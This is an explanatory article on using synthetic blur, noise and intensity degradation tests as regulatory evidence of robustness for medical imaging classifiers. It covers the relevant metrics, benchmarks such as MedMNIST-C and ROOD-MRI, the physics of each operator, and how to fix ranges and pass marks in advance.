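# Synthetic Image Degradation Tests as Evidence of Robustness for Medical Imaging Classifiers

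## What a degradation test is and what approval requires

A degradation test measures how much accuracy a medical imaging classifier loses when image quality falls. The tester takes real images from patients with established diagnoses, alters them with a known mathematical operation such as blurring, adding noise or changing the brightness, and compares the classifier's results on the original and altered images. Developers of diagnostic software can offer the results to a regulator as evidence that the software will work despite the ordinary variation in clinical image quality. Researchers disagree about how much weight this evidence deserves.

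A classifier that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays might give a patient with pneumonia a score of 0.56 (the figures here are invented). The software reports pneumonia at 0.50 or above, so it flags this patient. A tester then slightly blurs a copy of the X-ray, replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The blurred copy scores 0.47, and the software reports no pneumonia. The patient's lungs are the same in both images, so the blur alone explains the missed case.

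Such changed answers occur in real tests, though the clearest published count concerns skin rather than lungs. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, simple changes to brightness, contrast and orientation produced inconsistent melanoma predictions for 16 of 101 lesions in one test set. The median change in score across three test sets was only 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a small change can alter the prediction when the score is already close to the cut-off.

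### Scores, thresholds and AUC

A classifier is a program that sorts images into categories, here "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". It gives each image a numerical score, with higher scores meaning that disease is more likely, and reports disease when the score reaches a cut-off called the threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. Calculating either requires a reference standard, which is the best available evidence of each patient's true condition, such as the judgment of a panel of radiologists or a later biopsy.

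AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen image with disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can miss the failure in the pneumonia example. If the blur lowers every patient's score by 0.09, the order stays the same and so does AUC. But every pneumonia patient who scored between 0.50 and 0.59 now falls below the threshold, so sensitivity drops.

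Islam, Li and Glocker (2023), in *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, trained chest X-ray classifiers on images from Stanford and altered the test images in five ways (gamma, contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur) at six levels of strength. AUC held steady in most cases, but the true and false positive rates at a fixed threshold shifted, more so for conventional convolutional networks than for the newer transformer designs. A developer who reports only AUC could therefore pass a degradation test with software that misses more patients when images are degraded.

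### Why a good score at home may not travel

Developers usually hold back part of their data for testing. If they split one hospital's images at random, the held-out images come from the same scanners, technicians and mix of patients as the training images. A high score then shows that the classifier works on more images of that kind. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was developed on and the data it is used on. If scanners, settings or image processing cause the difference, it is called an acquisition shift, which blur and brightness tests are meant to imitate. Distribution shifts can also come from differences in patients or in how doctors record diagnoses.

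In an early and much-discussed study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays pooled from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland. Its AUC for pneumonia was 0.931 on held-out images from those two institutions and 0.815 on images from an Indiana hospital network. The Indiana figure is imprecise because it rests on only 39 pneumonia cases, but even the top of its 95% interval (0.745 to 0.885) is below 0.931. Internal results were clearly better than external ones in only three of the study's five comparisons.

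Differences between the hospitals explain the gap. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays carried a pneumonia label, against roughly 1% of the NIH ones. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone predicted those labels with an AUC of 0.861, and a network trained to identify the hospital from the X-ray was correct more than 99.9% of the time for both institutions. A pneumonia classifier can therefore perform much better on internal data by recognizing the hospital, which does not help in Indiana. Zech and colleagues checked this by building training sets with the same overall pneumonia rate but a roughly tenfold difference between the two hospitals. Internal performance rose compared with a balanced training set, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

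More recent work finds larger drops. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each of four public chest X-ray collections and tested every trained model on all four. A DenseNet161 trained on PadChest, a Spanish collection, had an average AUC of 0.944 on PadChest images, 0.814 on NIH images, 0.646 on Stanford images and 0.578 on images from Boston. With thresholds carried over unchanged, most of the external tests showed very high sensitivity and very low specificity, so in a clinic those models would flag nearly everyone.

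Some of that fall may have nothing to do with the images. Automated tools extracted most of the diagnostic labels from written radiology reports, and the tools differed between collections, so a classifier can score lower because two hospitals' labels disagree. A shift also does not always lower performance. A ResNet101 trained on the Stanford images scored 0.816 on Stanford data and 0.880 on the Spanish images. Scores usually fall, however, including for new systems. *LXNet* (Humayan, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) reported 96.1% accuracy in cross-validation for a small lung disease classifier and weaker results on outside data. The dataset also lacked patient identifiers, so the researchers could not rule out that images of the same person appeared on both sides of the split.

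### Equal scores, different models

A careful developer could find the hospital shortcut in the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a less visible problem. It calls a training process underspecified when the process can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, much as a set of equations with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set the model's starting state, determine which model the process returns.

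Their medical example used ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models had the same design and training data and differed only in random initialisation at the last stage of training. The researchers tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. AUC varied more between the models on the new camera than on the standard test set, and the new camera's smaller sample (287 images against 3,712) does not easily explain the difference. Two of the models had nearly identical calibration (the match between predicted and actual risk) on all four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

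The same team tested 50 copies of one network, differing only in random seed, on ordinary photographs, both clean and artificially damaged. On clean images, the copies' accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. Under heavy pixelation, the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points and average accuracy was 19.7%. A copy's accuracy on clean images or under one type of damage was a poor predictor of its accuracy under another type.

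A score on held-out images cannot distinguish a fragile model from a robust one, so a further test is necessary. But passing a blur test gives little assurance that a model will tolerate changes in contrast, and even less that it will work on a new scanner. A retrained model also needs to be tested again. Higher accuracy on clean images does not ensure robustness either. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) compared two networks on slides of colorectal tissue. The smaller network classified about 91% of clean images correctly but scored only 40% under random motion blur. The larger network was more accurate on clean images but scored 41% under the same blur.

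### From photographs to X-rays

These tests are usually modeled on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took a standard collection of everyday photographs and applied 15 types of corruption in four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each type has five severities, so every photograph has 75 altered versions.

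The aim was to measure average performance under common damage. That sets the benchmark apart from adversarial testing, which searches for the small change most harmful to one particular classifier. To score a classifier *f* on a corruption *c*, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up its error rates *E* over the five severities *s* and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network that serves as a yardstick:

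$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The division keeps a hard corruption such as fog from outweighing an easy one such as brightness. A second version of the formula first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it measures only the accuracy lost to corruption. ResNet-50, a later network, made far fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted photographs, but it also made far fewer on clean ones. On the second measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

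Medical researchers kept the design but changed the corruptions, because some, such as snow, do not occur in medical images. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) applies the five severity levels to 12 medical datasets, with corruptions suited to each type of image. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) follows the same tradition for chest X-rays, using noise, brightness and contrast changes.

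However, a benchmark and a regulatory test serve different purposes. ImageNet-C ranks networks against one another. Its severities run from 1 to 5 without reference to any real camera, its average weights them equally however rare they are in practice, and no score counts as failing. A test in support of approval has to back a claim about one device. It therefore needs a pre-specified range, which is the interval of severities over which the developer claims the device works, and a pass mark, which is the largest fall in performance that the test plan allows. The developer has to write both down before seeing any results.

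### What a regulator decides

Regulators decide whether a particular device is safe and effective enough to sell for a stated use in a stated group of patients. They do not certify classifiers as robust in general. Robustness still matters to their decision because the stated use normally includes clinics, scanners and operators that the developer never sampled.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes the decision, and it sorts devices into three classes by risk. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the agency has authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI. Most of them reached the market through 510(k) clearance, the usual route for moderate-risk devices. The manufacturer has to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and tested performance to a device already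 legally on sale, known as the predicate. The choice of predicate therefore largely determines which tests the new device needs.

A device of low or moderate risk with no suitable predicate can take the De Novo route. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it also creates a new device type, often with specific testing requirements that later products of that type must meet. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to supply clinical evidence. Only this last route formally ends in "approval", though people commonly use the word for all three.

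In the European Union, a manufacturer of diagnostic software generally needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state designates to assess medical devices. No single EU agency fills the FDA's role. The notified body checks the technical file and clinical evaluation against EU law and does not require a predicate. With the certificate, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the product and sell it across the Union.

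The evidence in these files differs in how close it comes to actual care. Bench evidence comes from controlled tests of the device on test objects, simulated inputs or stored data, with no patient under observation. For standalone evidence, the developer runs the software on images from real patients, with no clinician intervening, and scores the output against the reference standard. Clinical evidence shows how the device performs in medical use or something near it. In imaging, it often comes from a reader study, in which radiologists interpret the same cases with and without the software's help.

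A degradation test falls between bench and standalone evidence because it uses real patients and diagnoses, as a standalone study does, but artificial image defects, as a bench test does. The strength of a pass as evidence depends largely on whether the artificial defect adequately represents the image defects that occur in clinics.

### Three views of the evidence

One view is that degradation tests are sound bench evidence because they are repeatable and isolate a single cause. Islam and colleagues want them to become standard practice in the clinical validation of disease detection software. A second view is that only real images from several clinics are adequate evidence. *EMFE* (2026), which itself applies seven kinds of alteration to images of malaria-infected cells, warns that such tests cannot replace data from other microscopes and laboratories. A third view is that developers should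 simulate scanners and patients instead. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) generate counterfactual images, which show how a real X-ray might have looked from a different scanner. They argue that plain brightness and contrast changes can make a classifier seem more robust than it is.

These camps disagree on two questions. The first, an empirical one, is whether a classifier that passes a degradation test also performs well at a clinic that supplied none of its data. The second is what role regulation gives to a passing result, which could replace data from new clinics, serve as minor supporting evidence, or fall somewhere in between.

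## Simulating blur, noise and brightness change

Each alteration in a degradation test is an operator, a formula that turns one image into another. A parameter, such as the width of a blur, sets its severity. An operator supports a claim about clinics only if it resembles something that happens there, and published tests are often imprecise about this resemblance. Navarro, Watanabe and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging*, used Gaussian blur to represent patients moving during the scan. *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts* (2026) used it to represent differences in sharpness between CT scanners. The second use is easier to defend because Gaussian blur spreads an image equally in all directions, whereas movement smears it along the direction of travel.

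In the formulas below, *I*(*x*) is the original value of the pixel at position *x*, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and *I*′(*x*) is the altered value.

### Blur

The weights that a blur uses to average neighbouring pixels form a table, *k*, called the kernel:

$$I'(x) = \sum_{u} k(u)\, I(x-u), \qquad \sum_{u} k(u) = 1$$

The blur kernel's weights add up to 1, so the image keeps its overall brightness. The kernel's shape determines which physical cause of blur it can represent.

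- **Gaussian:** the weights fall off smoothly in every direction, in proportion to exp(−|*u*|²/2σ²), where σ sets the width. This is a reasonable model of a radiography system's own unsharpness, which comes from the size of the X-ray source and the spread of light inside the detector.
- **Defocus:** the weights are equal inside a disc of radius *r* and zero outside it. A badly focused lens turns each point into such a disc, so this kernel suits retinal cameras and microscopes. An X-ray machine has no lens to misfocus.
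- **Motion:** the weights lie along a line whose length is the distance moved during the exposure. The adapted ImageNet-C code in YAMLE, an open-source Python library, tilts the line at a random angle of up to 45 degrees either way.

The name given to a corruption does not always match how it was simulated. *Complexity-Driven Adversarial Validation for Corrupted Medical Imaging Data* (2026) reports results for "motion blur" that it produced with a Gaussian kernel, so the results apply to a general loss of sharpness rather than to movement.

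Engineers measure the loss of fine detail with the modulation transfer function, or MTF. Imagine a pattern of light and dark stripes that repeats *f* times per pixel. Blurring leaves the spacing of the stripes alone but weakens the contrast between them, and MTF(*f*) is the fraction of contrast that survives. It equals the magnitude of the kernel's Fourier transform. For a Gaussian, a disc and a uniform line of length *L*, it is:

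$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}, \qquad \left|\frac{2J_1(2\pi r f)}{2\pi r f}\right|, \qquad \left|\frac{\sin(\pi L f)}{\pi L f}\right|$$

Here *J*₁ is a Bessel function, a standard wave-like curve, and the third formula applies to stripes at right angles to the movement.

A Gaussian blur with σ = 1.5 pixels reduces contrast smoothly as detail gets finer, preserving 84% of the contrast in stripes that repeat every 16 pixels, 50% at 8 pixels and 6% at 4 pixels. A disc blur with a radius of 3 pixels erases stripes that repeat about every 4.9 pixels, but slightly finer stripes reappear with light and dark swapped. Motion blur erases some stripes that run across the direction of movement and leaves stripes parallel to it intact. Images blurred in these three ways can look about equally unsharp but have lost different information, so a classifier that tolerates one kind of blur may fail on another.

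When one Gaussian blur follows another, the squares of their widths add. Turning an image from a scanner with 0.2 mm of blur into one with 0.3 mm therefore requires adding a blur of √(0.3² − 0.2²), or about 0.22 mm. Adding blur can imitate a less sharp scanner but not a sharper one, so a blur test doesn't cover the acquisition shift that occurs when a clinic buys a better detector.

### Noise

The simplest noise operator adds an independent random error to every pixel:

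$$I'(x) = I(x) + n(x), \qquad n(x) \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The errors follow a Gaussian distribution and have the same typical size in dark and bright areas. This is a fair model of a detector's electronic readout noise, which does not depend on the radiation dose.

Most of the noise in a well-exposed X-ray image has a different origin. X-rays arrive as separate photons at random moments, so two identical exposures give slightly different counts. If an average of λ photons reach a pixel, the count follows a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of √λ. The noise relative to the signal is:

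$$\frac{\sqrt{\lambda}}{\lambda} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda}}$$

Halving the dose halves λ, so the relative noise becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda/2}} = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda}}$$

and rises by a factor of about 1.41. A pixel that receives 10,000 photons has 1% noise, and at half the dose it has 1.41%.

ImageNet-C includes an operator of this kind, called shot noise. In the YAMLE code, the operator multiplies each pixel by a constant *c*, draws a Poisson count with that mean, and divides the count by *c*. The constant is the number of photons that a white pixel represents. For images more than 64 pixels wide, *c* falls from 60 at the lowest severity to 3 at the highest, so the noise in a white pixel rises from 13% to 58%.

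This operator adds noise as if the original image had none, but a real radiograph already contains photon noise, and the variances add. A tester who sets *c* to match the dose the patient received therefore doubles the noise variance and unintentionally simulates half that dose.

A stored radiograph usually shows the logarithm of the photon count, with dense tissue in white, so the brightest pixels are those that received the fewest photons. The logarithm of a count *N* has a standard deviation of roughly 1/√*N*. If 10,000 photons per pixel pass through the lung and 100 through the spine, the noise is about ten times greater over the spine. Shot noise applied to the stored image also increases with brightness, but only as its square root, so a pixel four times brighter has twice the noise. Uniform Gaussian noise is the same at every brightness. A classifier could pass a Gaussian noise test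 and still miss a nodule behind the heart in a low-dose image, where few photons reach the detector.

Navarro and colleagues grouped Gaussian, shot and impulse noise as results of the trade-off between radiation dose and image quality. Only the severity of shot noise converts directly into dose. Impulse noise turns scattered pixels black or white, which looks more like the effect of faulty detector elements or data transmission errors.

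### Brightness, contrast and clipping

"Brightness change" can mean several operations. The table below shows what four intensity operators do to a dark pixel and a light one, assuming the image has a mean of 0.5.

| Operator | Formula | Pixel at 0.2 | Pixel at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset, *b* = 0.3 | *I* + *b* | 0.50 | 1.10, clipped to 1 |
| Scaling, *a* = 1.5 | *aI* | 0.30 | 1.20, clipped to 1 |
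| Contrast, *c* = 1.7 | mean + *c*(*I* − mean) | −0.01, clipped to 0 | 1.01, clipped to 1 |
| Gamma, γ = 1.7 | *I*^γ | 0.06 | 0.68 |

Stammel and colleagues used the last three settings in their comparison of simple operators with generated images. ImageNet-C's brightness operator adds an offset, while *Cracks in Embeddings* multiplies by factors from 0.3 to 2.2, so their brightness results are not directly comparable.

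Clipping sets any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. Two pixels that differed before can both end up white, and no later step can recover the difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, multiplying pixel values by 2.2 would clip every pixel that started above about 0.45. A steep fall in accuracy at that severity may show only that clipping has erased the lesion.

Changing the brightness or gamma of a stored image models differences in how manufacturers process images for display better than it models differences in exposure. *Cracks in Embeddings* describes its brightness multiplication as a simulation of exposure differences between scanners. Higher exposure does multiply the raw photon counts, but taking the logarithm turns that multiplication into an offset, since ln(*aN*) = ln *a* + ln *N*, and most digital systems then rescale the image to a standard appearance. An overexposed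 digital radiograph therefore tends to look normal, with less noise than usual.

### When normalisation makes the test empty

Many classifiers adjust the intensities of each image before analysing it. A common method, z-score normalisation, subtracts the image's own mean μ and divides by its own standard deviation *s*. Suppose a tester applies a linear change, *I*′ = *aI* + *b*, with *a* greater than zero. The new mean is *a*μ + *b* and the new standard deviation is *as*, so the normalised value is:

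$$\frac{(aI + b) - (a\mu + b)}{as} = \frac{I-\mu}{s}$$

The change cancels exactly, so the network receives the same numbers as before. Offset, scaling and contrast are all linear changes of this form. Measured accuracy does not fall, however fragile the network is, so the test provides no evidence of robustness.

Per-image normalisation cancels a multiplicative brightness change until pixels clip. For example, a three-pixel image with values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 has normalised values of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, which normalise to the same three numbers. Multiplying by 2.2 pushes the last pixel to 1.32, which clips to 1, and the normalised values become −1.38, 0.44 and 0.94. The network receives a different input only in the second case, entirely because of clipping.

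Normalisation does not remove a gamma change, because gamma is not linear. Linear changes also remain if the software subtracts fixed constants calculated from the training data instead of each image's own mean. A tester can check whether a change remains by comparing the arrays that enter the network for the original and altered images.

A developer can fairly claim that a device which normalises every image is immune to linear changes in the stored file. But this immunity follows from the arithmetic of normalisation, so an untrained network has it too. It does not extend to a real change of exposure, which alters the noise as well as the brightness. *EMFE* sensibly sent its altered cell images through the complete, unmodified software, including colour normalisation. This tests the product as users would run it, but the results need a note on which alterations reached the classifier.

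### Where the operator enters the imaging chain

Before a classifier scores a medical image, the scanner records raw detector data, the scanner's software turns the data into a stored image, and the classifier's software crops, resizes and normalises that image into a model input. Applying the same blur, noise or brightness change at different stages can have very different effects.

Real CT noise has a texture, because errors in neighbouring pixels tend to be correlated. A CT scanner takes X-ray measurements from many angles, and a computer reconstructs slices of the body from them. Each measurement contributes to every pixel along the beam's path, so a single random error spreads across the slice. The reconstruction software then filters the result, which makes the grain finer or coarser depending on the setting. Streaks also appear across the shoulders and hips, where few photons get through.

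Noise that a tester adds to each pixel after reconstruction looks like television static and lacks the blotchy texture of real noise, even when the standard deviations match. A network can average out static more easily than blotches the size of a small lesion, so the test may overstate the classifier's robustness. Testers can fix this by adding noise to the raw measurements and reconstructing the slices again, but hospitals seldom keep raw data. Researchers who simulate whole scanners don't need stored data because they generate the measurements themselves.

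Blurring a stored image also reduces its noise, because it averages neighbouring pixels. A Gaussian blur with σ = 1.5 pixels cuts independent pixel noise to about a fifth of its original level. A patient's movement, by contrast, blurs the anatomy before the detector counts the photons, so the photon noise remains. The artificial image is therefore softer and less noisy than the real one would be, unless the tester adds noise back after blurring.

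Noise added before an image is resized can be much weaker in the model input than the same noise added afterwards. If a radiograph is 3,072 pixels wide and the classifier accepts images 224 pixels wide, each input pixel covers about 14 by 14 stored pixels. If the resizing software averages those pixels, noise that is independent from pixel to pixel shrinks by a factor of about 14, so noise equal to 10% of the intensity range in the stored image falls to about 0.7% in the model input. If the tester adds the noise after resizing, it stays at 10%.

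The physical size of a grey level also depends on the intensity window used to convert the scan. CT values are measured in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale that fixes water at 0 and air at −1,000. *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts* kept a 400-HU window around soft tissue and mapped it to grey levels from 0 to 255, so each level spans about 1.6 HU. At that scale, the paper's stronger noise setting of 25 grey levels would equal about 39 HU. With a window twice as wide, the same setting would add twice as much noise in HU.

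### Converting pixels to millimetres

Severities in pixels conceal the same problem for blur. Consider a chest radiograph that covers a width of 430 mm, which the classifier's software resizes to 224 pixels. Each pixel is then:

$$\frac{430\ \text{mm}}{224} = 1.92\ \text{mm}$$

A blur of 1.5 pixels, which Stammel and colleagues used, would be about 2.9 mm wide on this image and would halve the contrast of stripes 15 mm apart. A patient who fails to hold their breath could plausibly move enough to cause this much blur, but two working detectors would differ in sharpness by far less. ImageNet-C's Gaussian blur, which the YAMLE code sets at 1 to 6 pixels, would be 1.9 to 11.5 mm wide.

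A physical blur of 0.3 mm is closer to a difference between detectors. On the resized image, where each pixel is 1.92 mm, that blur is 0.16 pixels. A Gaussian kernel that narrow gives each neighbouring pixel about a billionth of the central pixel's weight, so software that samples the kernel at pixel centres returns an unchanged image. The tester therefore has to apply the blur before resizing. In a stored image 3,072 pixels wide, each pixel is 0.14 mm and the blur is 2.1 pixels, which is wide enough for the software to apply.

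Even then, the blur has little effect on the image that reaches the network. The finest stripes that a 224-pixel image can hold repeat every two pixels, or 3.8 mm, and a 0.3 mm blur preserves 89% of their contrast. The classifier would probably pass, because resizing has already discarded most of the detail that the blur affects. That result applies to this device but would not carry over to a version that accepts larger images. A test report that gives blur only in pixels, without the input size and field of view, cannot be compared with any scanner's specification. Choosing the range of severities is a separate task that requires physical units.

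### How MedMNIST-C matches operators to image types

Di Salvo and colleagues chose the operators for MedMNIST-C by searching the literature for defects common in each type of image. All 12 datasets receive JPEG compression and pixelation, which imitates an enlarged low-resolution image. The other operators vary by dataset.

| Image type | Noise | Blur | Intensity | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, blood cells | none | defocus, motion | brightness, contrast, saturation | stain deposits, air bubbles |
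| Chest X-ray, abdominal CT | Gaussian, speckle, impulse, shot | Gaussian | brightness, contrast, gamma | none |
| Skin lesions | Gaussian, speckle, impulse, shot | defocus, motion, zoom | brightness, contrast | black corners, printed characters |
| Retinal photographs | Gaussian, speckle | defocus, motion | lower brightness, lower contrast | none |
| High-throughput microscopy | impulse | Gaussian | brightness, contrast | none |
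| Retinal OCT | speckle | defocus, motion | lower contrast | none |
| Breast ultrasound | speckle | motion | brightness, lower contrast | none |

Several choices of simulated degradation closely follow the physics of imaging. Speckle is noise that grows in proportion to brightness. It suits ultrasound and optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to image the layers of the retina, because both form images from scattered waves. Only optical images receive defocus blur, and only slide images receive simulated air bubbles.

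The operators are strong enough to expose large differences between networks. Averaged over the 12 datasets, balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies for each class) fell from 75.4% on clean images to 56.2% on altered ones for a ResNet50, but only from 78.9% to 72.0% for a vision transformer.

The benchmark differs from real medical imaging in several ways. It has no MRI, and it uses the same list of corruptions for X-ray and CT, although CT noise has a distinct texture. That list also omits the streaks caused by metal implants. The benchmark darkens retinal photographs but never brightens them, yet *Complexity-Driven Adversarial Validation for Corrupted Medical Imaging Data* notes that excess brightness can hide the tiny haemorrhages of diabetic eye disease. It applies corruptions after the images have been resized to 224 by 224 pixels, and only one type at a time, whereas a portable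 X-ray of a restless patient may be blurred, noisy and badly exposed at once.

The code is a better guide than the paper for reproducing the benchmark. For retinal photographs, the paper's text lists Gaussian and defocus blur, but its summary table lists defocus and motion blur. The software package on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, has every operator and its settings in a single file.

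Di Salvo and colleagues also trained a ResNet18 on images randomly altered with these operators, which raised its average AUC on the altered test sets by 9.2 percentage points. When they left one family of operators out of training and tested on that family, the gain was 4.0 points. More than half of the improvement therefore depended on training with the kinds of damage used in the test. A developer who trains on the test's own operators can expect a better result without a matching gain in robustness to other kinds of damage, so the test report should list the alterations used in training.

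### How ROOD-MRI simulates MRI artefacts

MRI needs different operators because the scanner measures the strength of wave patterns at many spatial frequencies rather than recording an image directly. A Fourier transform converts these measurements, called k-space, into an image, so an error in one part of k-space affects the whole image. *ROOD-MRI* (Boone, Biparva and colleagues, 2022) presents 11 operators built around this process, each with five severities. It tests segmentation networks, which outline structures in the brain, not classifiers, but the operators work on any MRI scan.

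Their noise operator adds independent Gaussian errors to the two components of the MRI signal, written as a complex number, and takes the magnitude:

$$I'(x) = \left| I(x) + N_1(x) + i\,N_2(x) \right|$$

The resulting magnitude follows a Rician distribution. In bright tissue, the noise closely resembles Gaussian noise. In the dark background, the true signal is zero but the magnitude cannot be negative, so the average rises to about 1.25 times the noise level and black areas turn grey. Plain additive noise does not produce this effect.

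Other operators imitate faults that have no counterpart in photography:

- **Bias field:** the operator multiplies the image by *e*^*B*(*x*), where *B* is a smooth random polynomial. One side of the head becomes gradually brighter than the other, as happens when the scanner's sensitivity is uneven.
- **Ghosting:** the operator sets every *N*th plane of k-space to zero, sparing the centre. Faint shifted copies of the head appear, like those that breathing or a heartbeat can cause.
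- **Random motion:** the operator shifts and rotates copies of the scan, then splices together segments of their k-space, as if the patient had changed position partway through.

The remaining operators change contrast by raising or lowering gamma, smooth the image, reduce its resolution in one or all directions, and shift or warp the anatomy.

Noise lowered the scores the most. Boone and colleagues scored each outline with the Dice coefficient, which is 1 for perfect overlap with an expert's outline and 0 for none. When the noise rose from 0.16 to 0.32 of the image's standard deviation, the average score fell by at least half on all three tasks, although a trained reader could still outline the lesions at a noise level of 0.80. Ghosting caused a different kind of error, because it put copies of the skull over the brain and the network marked them as lesions. After smoothing, the network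 also marked the patient's actual skull as lesions.

Networks trained on noisy scans handled noise up to the highest level in their training data, but their performance fell sharply beyond it.

The order of processing limits some of these results. Boone and colleagues corrected every scan for uneven brightness before they applied the operators. The artificial bias field therefore reached the network uncorrected, and a product that corrects each incoming scan would probably be less affected. Their software also applies z-score normalisation to every scan, which would have cancelled a linear brightness change but not a gamma change.

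ROOD-MRI computes k-space from finished images, so it lacks the phase information and separate coil signals of the original measurement. It does not simulate the distortion around metal implants or wrap-around, in which anatomy outside the field of view appears on the opposite side of the image. For scans with several sequences, testers must also decide which sequences to degrade. *MID* (2026) applied ghosting, Rician noise and random motion to one type of prostate image and left the accompanying diffusion map clean. This fits a patient who moved during one sequence, but a noisier scanner would degrade both.

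The severity levels have the least evidence behind them. Boone and colleagues wanted them to cover the variation between real imaging sites, but found few measurements of that variation and no simple way to convert such measurements into operator settings. So they chose the levels by eye, based on their experience with multi-site studies.

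## Fixing the ranges, sample size and pass mark in advance

Degradation severities chosen by eye are good enough for comparing research networks, but a claim about one device needs severities that match the images at the clinics that will use it. A developer who had already seen the results could narrow the range of severities or relax the pass mark until the device passed, and nobody reading the test report could tell.

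The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance that does not bind manufacturers, asks for this discipline in validation studies generally. The agency recommends finalising the protocol and statistical plan before the study begins, and not adjusting the model in response to the test data. For a degradation test, the plan could run as follows:

1. List the hazards that can spoil an image, and choose an operator for each.
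2. Measure image quality at the intended clinics.
3. Set the limits of each range from those measurements.
4. Choose the severities and combinations to test.
5. Fix the pass mark and calculate how many patients the test needs.
6. Lock the model, its threshold, the operator code and the random seeds.
7. Run the test once and report every result.

The random seeds matter because noise operators produce a different image each time they run, so a developer could rerun the test until the classifier happened to do well. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of software that looks for people in aerial rescue photographs, computes each seed from the image's identifier, the type of corruption and the severity, so anyone can regenerate the same altered images.

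### From hazards to ranges

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) show how to carry out the first step. They began with CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 ways computer vision can go wrong, and kept the 954 that a change to a single image could represent. Of 50 image transformations in two software libraries, 45 matched a hazard on the list, and 31 of those could vary continuously. They tested eight of the transformations.

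Their task was recognising cars, so a medical developer would need a different list of hazards. For portable chest X-rays, it might include movement, low dose, scattered radiation and a pacemaker covering part of the lung. No blur or noise operator can imitate the pacemaker. Developers are more likely to notice such gaps if they start from hazards rather than from a software library.

The developer then needs a physical measurement for each hazard. Images of a test object show how sharp a scanner is, but only patient images include blur from movement. Estimating blur from patient images is harder, because the software has to distinguish it from naturally smooth anatomy.

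Suppose the 99th percentile of measured blur is 0.5 mm, and the test images already have 0.2 mm. Since the squares of blur widths add, the tester applies about 0.46 mm to reach 0.5 mm. The tester can use both the 1st and 99th percentiles as limits for brightness, but adding blur can test only the upper limit for blur.

Estimating extreme percentiles requires a fair number of images. The blurriest of 100 randomly chosen images has only a 63% chance of lying beyond the true 99th percentile (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Raising that chance to 95% requires 299 images.

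Those images also have to come from enough clinics. If nine large clinics supply 1,000 images each and a small one with an old scanner supplies 50, the small clinic contributes 0.55% of the images, so a limit set at the pooled 99th percentile could exclude everything from that clinic. Calculating the percentile separately for each clinic and setting the limit at the worst of them avoids this.

A range from the 1st to the 99th percentile leaves out 2% of images. With six independent measures of quality, about 11% of images (1 − 0.98⁶) fall outside at least one range. The test supports no claim about those images, so the developer has to warn users about them or build software that rejects them.

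Hu and colleagues instead based their limits on human performance. About 2,000 online participants saw original and altered photographs for a fifth of a second each and decided whether each contained a car. The limit was the amount of visible change at which human accuracy fell significantly. This method identifies images that a machine should handle, but it doesn't measure how often they occur. A medical test needs to do both, because a clinic may regularly produce images that no radiologist could read.

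### Which severities to test

Testing only at the limits of the range takes the least work, but it assumes that performance falls steadily as severity rises, so that a pass at the limit implies a pass at every lower severity. That assumption is plausible for noise but less certain for defocus blur, which can erase some patterns and then restore them as it increases.

A grid of intermediate severities checks the assumption, but grids grow quickly. Five severities each of blur, noise and brightness make 125 combinations.

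Random sampling handles combinations better. Zhang and colleagues use it to estimate probabilistic robustness, the probability that a classifier gives the correct answer when the alteration is random. They define it for any random change within a fixed distance of the original image. For an operator *T* whose severity *s* follows a distribution *p*, the probabilistic robustness of classifier *f* on an image *x* with correct label *y* is:

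$$R(x) = \Pr_{s \sim p}\left[f(T_s(x)) = y\right]$$

The tester draws many severities from *p*, counts the share of correct answers for each image and averages over patients.

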